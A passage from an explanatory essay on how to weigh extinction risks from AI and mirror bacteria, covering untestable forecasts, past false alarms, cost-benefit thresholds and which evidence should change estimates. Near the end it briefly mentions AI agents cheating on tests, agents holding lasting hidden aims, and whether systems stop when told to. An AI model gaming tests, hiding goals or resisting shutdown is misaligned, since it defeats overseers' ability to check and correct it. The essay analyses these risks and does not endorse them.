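lives, and would take priority over saving 1,000 people who are certainly in danger. But nobody can measure so small a change, or tell whether a particular action would lower the risk or raise it. Ignoring every chance below some limit doesn't fully solve the problem. Someone who ignored all one in a million risks would accept 10,000 separate dangers of that size, which together come to about 1 per cent.

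ÓhÉigeartaigh reports a related fear that governments could use the threat of extinction to justify authoritarian rule or a pre-emptive military attack. A proper calculation would include the harm done by such measures, and an attack on a nuclear power could easily increase the danger it was supposed to reduce. But frightened leaders may leave out these harms. That is a good reason to keep legal limits on what governments may do in an emergency, even when someone's calculation favours breaking them.

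### Scenarios that nobody can test

No experiment could show that an AI system would kill everyone without risking that outcome. If a prediction of extinction also has no deadline, humanity's continued survival can't refute it. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore argue that people learn little from a probability of extinction unless it is given with a time period and its assumptions.

*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that Irving gave no deadline for his estimate of about 50 per cent. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Williams's estimate is more alarming but easier to test. Consider someone who thinks it equally likely that the true risk over those years is 70 per cent or 1 per cent. If three years passed without regulation or a slowdown and people were still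 alive, that person should give the higher figure a probability of only

0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.99) ≈ 0.23

or 23 per cent. If governments did regulate AI, survival would not count against Williams, because his condition would not hold.

Researchers can test many of the steps in a scenario without waiting for the final outcome, as they could with mirror bacteria. The objection is a good reason to ignore a scenario whose supporters cannot name any observation that would lower their estimate.

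### Past alarms

Many people once feared that population growth would cause civilisation to collapse, but researchers increasingly expect the world's population to peak this century. Gray goo also came to seem much less likely. Sceptics see warnings about AI and mirror bacteria as the latest in this series of fears.

Why past alarms faded matters more than how many there were. Before American physicists switched on a powerful particle collider in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites published estimates of the risk from 1 in 100,000 down to 1 in 50 million. The best reassurance was that particles from space constantly collide at much higher energies without destroying anything. There is no similar natural evidence about superintelligence or, as far as anyone knows, mirror bacteria,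 so the collider's safety gives us little reason to think either is safe.

People have prevented some disasters by heeding warnings. In 1974 chemists warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to phase them out. The ozone layer is now recovering. Counting that warning as a false alarm would make such warnings seem less reliable than they are.

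Past alarms still count against a new one if the people raising it cannot explain how the disaster would happen.

### Distraction from present harm

ÓhÉigeartaigh describes critics who argue that concern about humanity as a whole draws attention away from people who already face catastrophe, particularly marginalised and indigenous peoples. Others say talk of AI causing extinction helps companies avoid questions about biased software or lost jobs.

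Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested part of this argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all, people read news headlines that presented AI as a threat to humanity, described its present harms or emphasised its benefits. The headlines about a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Participants worried much more about present harms than about catastrophe, whichever headlines they read.

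AI researchers have similar priorities. In the AI Impacts survey, 83 per cent thought AI helping to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of a powerful AI system with badly chosen aims. Portfolio also cites a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main worry.

Hoes and Gilardi's results are strong evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of worry, so that worrying more about extinction means worrying less about everything else. But the participants read only a few headlines, which is different from years of news coverage, and the experiments did not measure what governments do. Legislatures have limited time, so work on superintelligence leaves less for problems like biased software. The conflict is smaller when one measure helps with both, as independent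 audits of AI systems might.

### When is a danger likely enough to act on?

Saying that nobody can rule out a danger means only that its probability is above zero. That is true of many imaginary disasters, so it isn't enough to decide how much to do about a particular one. Whether a danger is likely enough to act on depends on what people would have to give up to act and how much acting would help.

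Suppose a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk of human extinction this century, and that the world is willing to pay 1 million dollars to save one life. American government agencies use a figure of more than 10 million. Counting only the 8.2 billion people now alive, a risk of 1 in 10 makes the precaution worth

0.1 × 0.1 × 8.2 billion × $1 million = $82 trillion

If the risk is 1 in 10,000, the precaution is worth $82 billion. The next table shows how high the risk would have to be to justify different costs.

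| Cost of the precaution | Lowest risk that justifies it | Worth it at 1 in 10? | Worth it at 1 in 10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 1 in 82,000 | Yes | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 1 in 820 | Yes | No |
| $20 trillion | 1 in 41 | Yes | No |
| $100 trillion | 1 in 8 | No | No |

Ten billion dollars might pay for better disease monitoring or safety research, while a long worldwide halt to AI development could cost trillions. People whose estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 1,000 can therefore still agree on the cheapest measure. In the 2022 tournament, the specialists' median of 3 per cent for extinction by AI would have justified every precaution in the table except the most expensive. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent, about 1 in 260, would have justified the first two.

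The result depends just as much on how well the precaution works. If the 10 billion dollar measure removed only 1 per cent of the risk, it would no longer be worth its cost at a risk of 1 in 10,000. Precautions can also cause deaths, for example by delaying new medicines. Someone who gave weight to future generations would take precautions at a lower risk than the table indicates.

A sensible rule will also produce many false alarms. If 820 unrelated dangers each had a 1 in 820 chance of causing human extinction, the world would do no worse on average by spending a trillion dollars on each, even though most would never have happened. But that would cost 820 trillion dollars, several times the world's annual income. Governments that can't afford every worthwhile precaution have to choose the ones that reduce the risk most for the money.

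### What should change someone's mind?

A new observation should raise an estimate only if it is more likely when the danger is real than when it isn't. Someone who gives extinction by AI a 1 per cent chance, and then sees something four times as likely if the danger is real than if it isn't, should raise the estimate to about 4 per cent. Another case of an AI agent cheating on a test should hardly change the estimate, because believers and sceptics both expect more such cases.

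Evidence that an agent had a lasting hidden aim should raise the estimate much more, and so should robots that ran and repaired a power station for a year without human help. It would be reassuring if several generations of more capable systems reliably stopped when told to, in tests they could not recognise as tests.

The speed of progress matters too. The panel's median expert expects AI to complete eight-hour software tasks 80 per cent of the time by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. Reaching that level sooner would be a reason to give more weight to the panel's estimates for rapid progress, in which the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 is five times as high. A long period without progress would be a reason to give them less.

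Panel members also disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a much larger one. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did 100 billion dollars of damage. Everyone would have a reason to lower their estimates if governments responded to the first such event with effective rules, and sceptics would have a reason to raise theirs if similar events kept happening and nobody could stop them.

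Laboratory tests on mirror nutrients and immune cells would be the most informative evidence about mirror bacteria. The danger would be closer if someone began building a mirror cell. A binding worldwide ban would make a disaster less likely but would not show that the bacteria were harmless.
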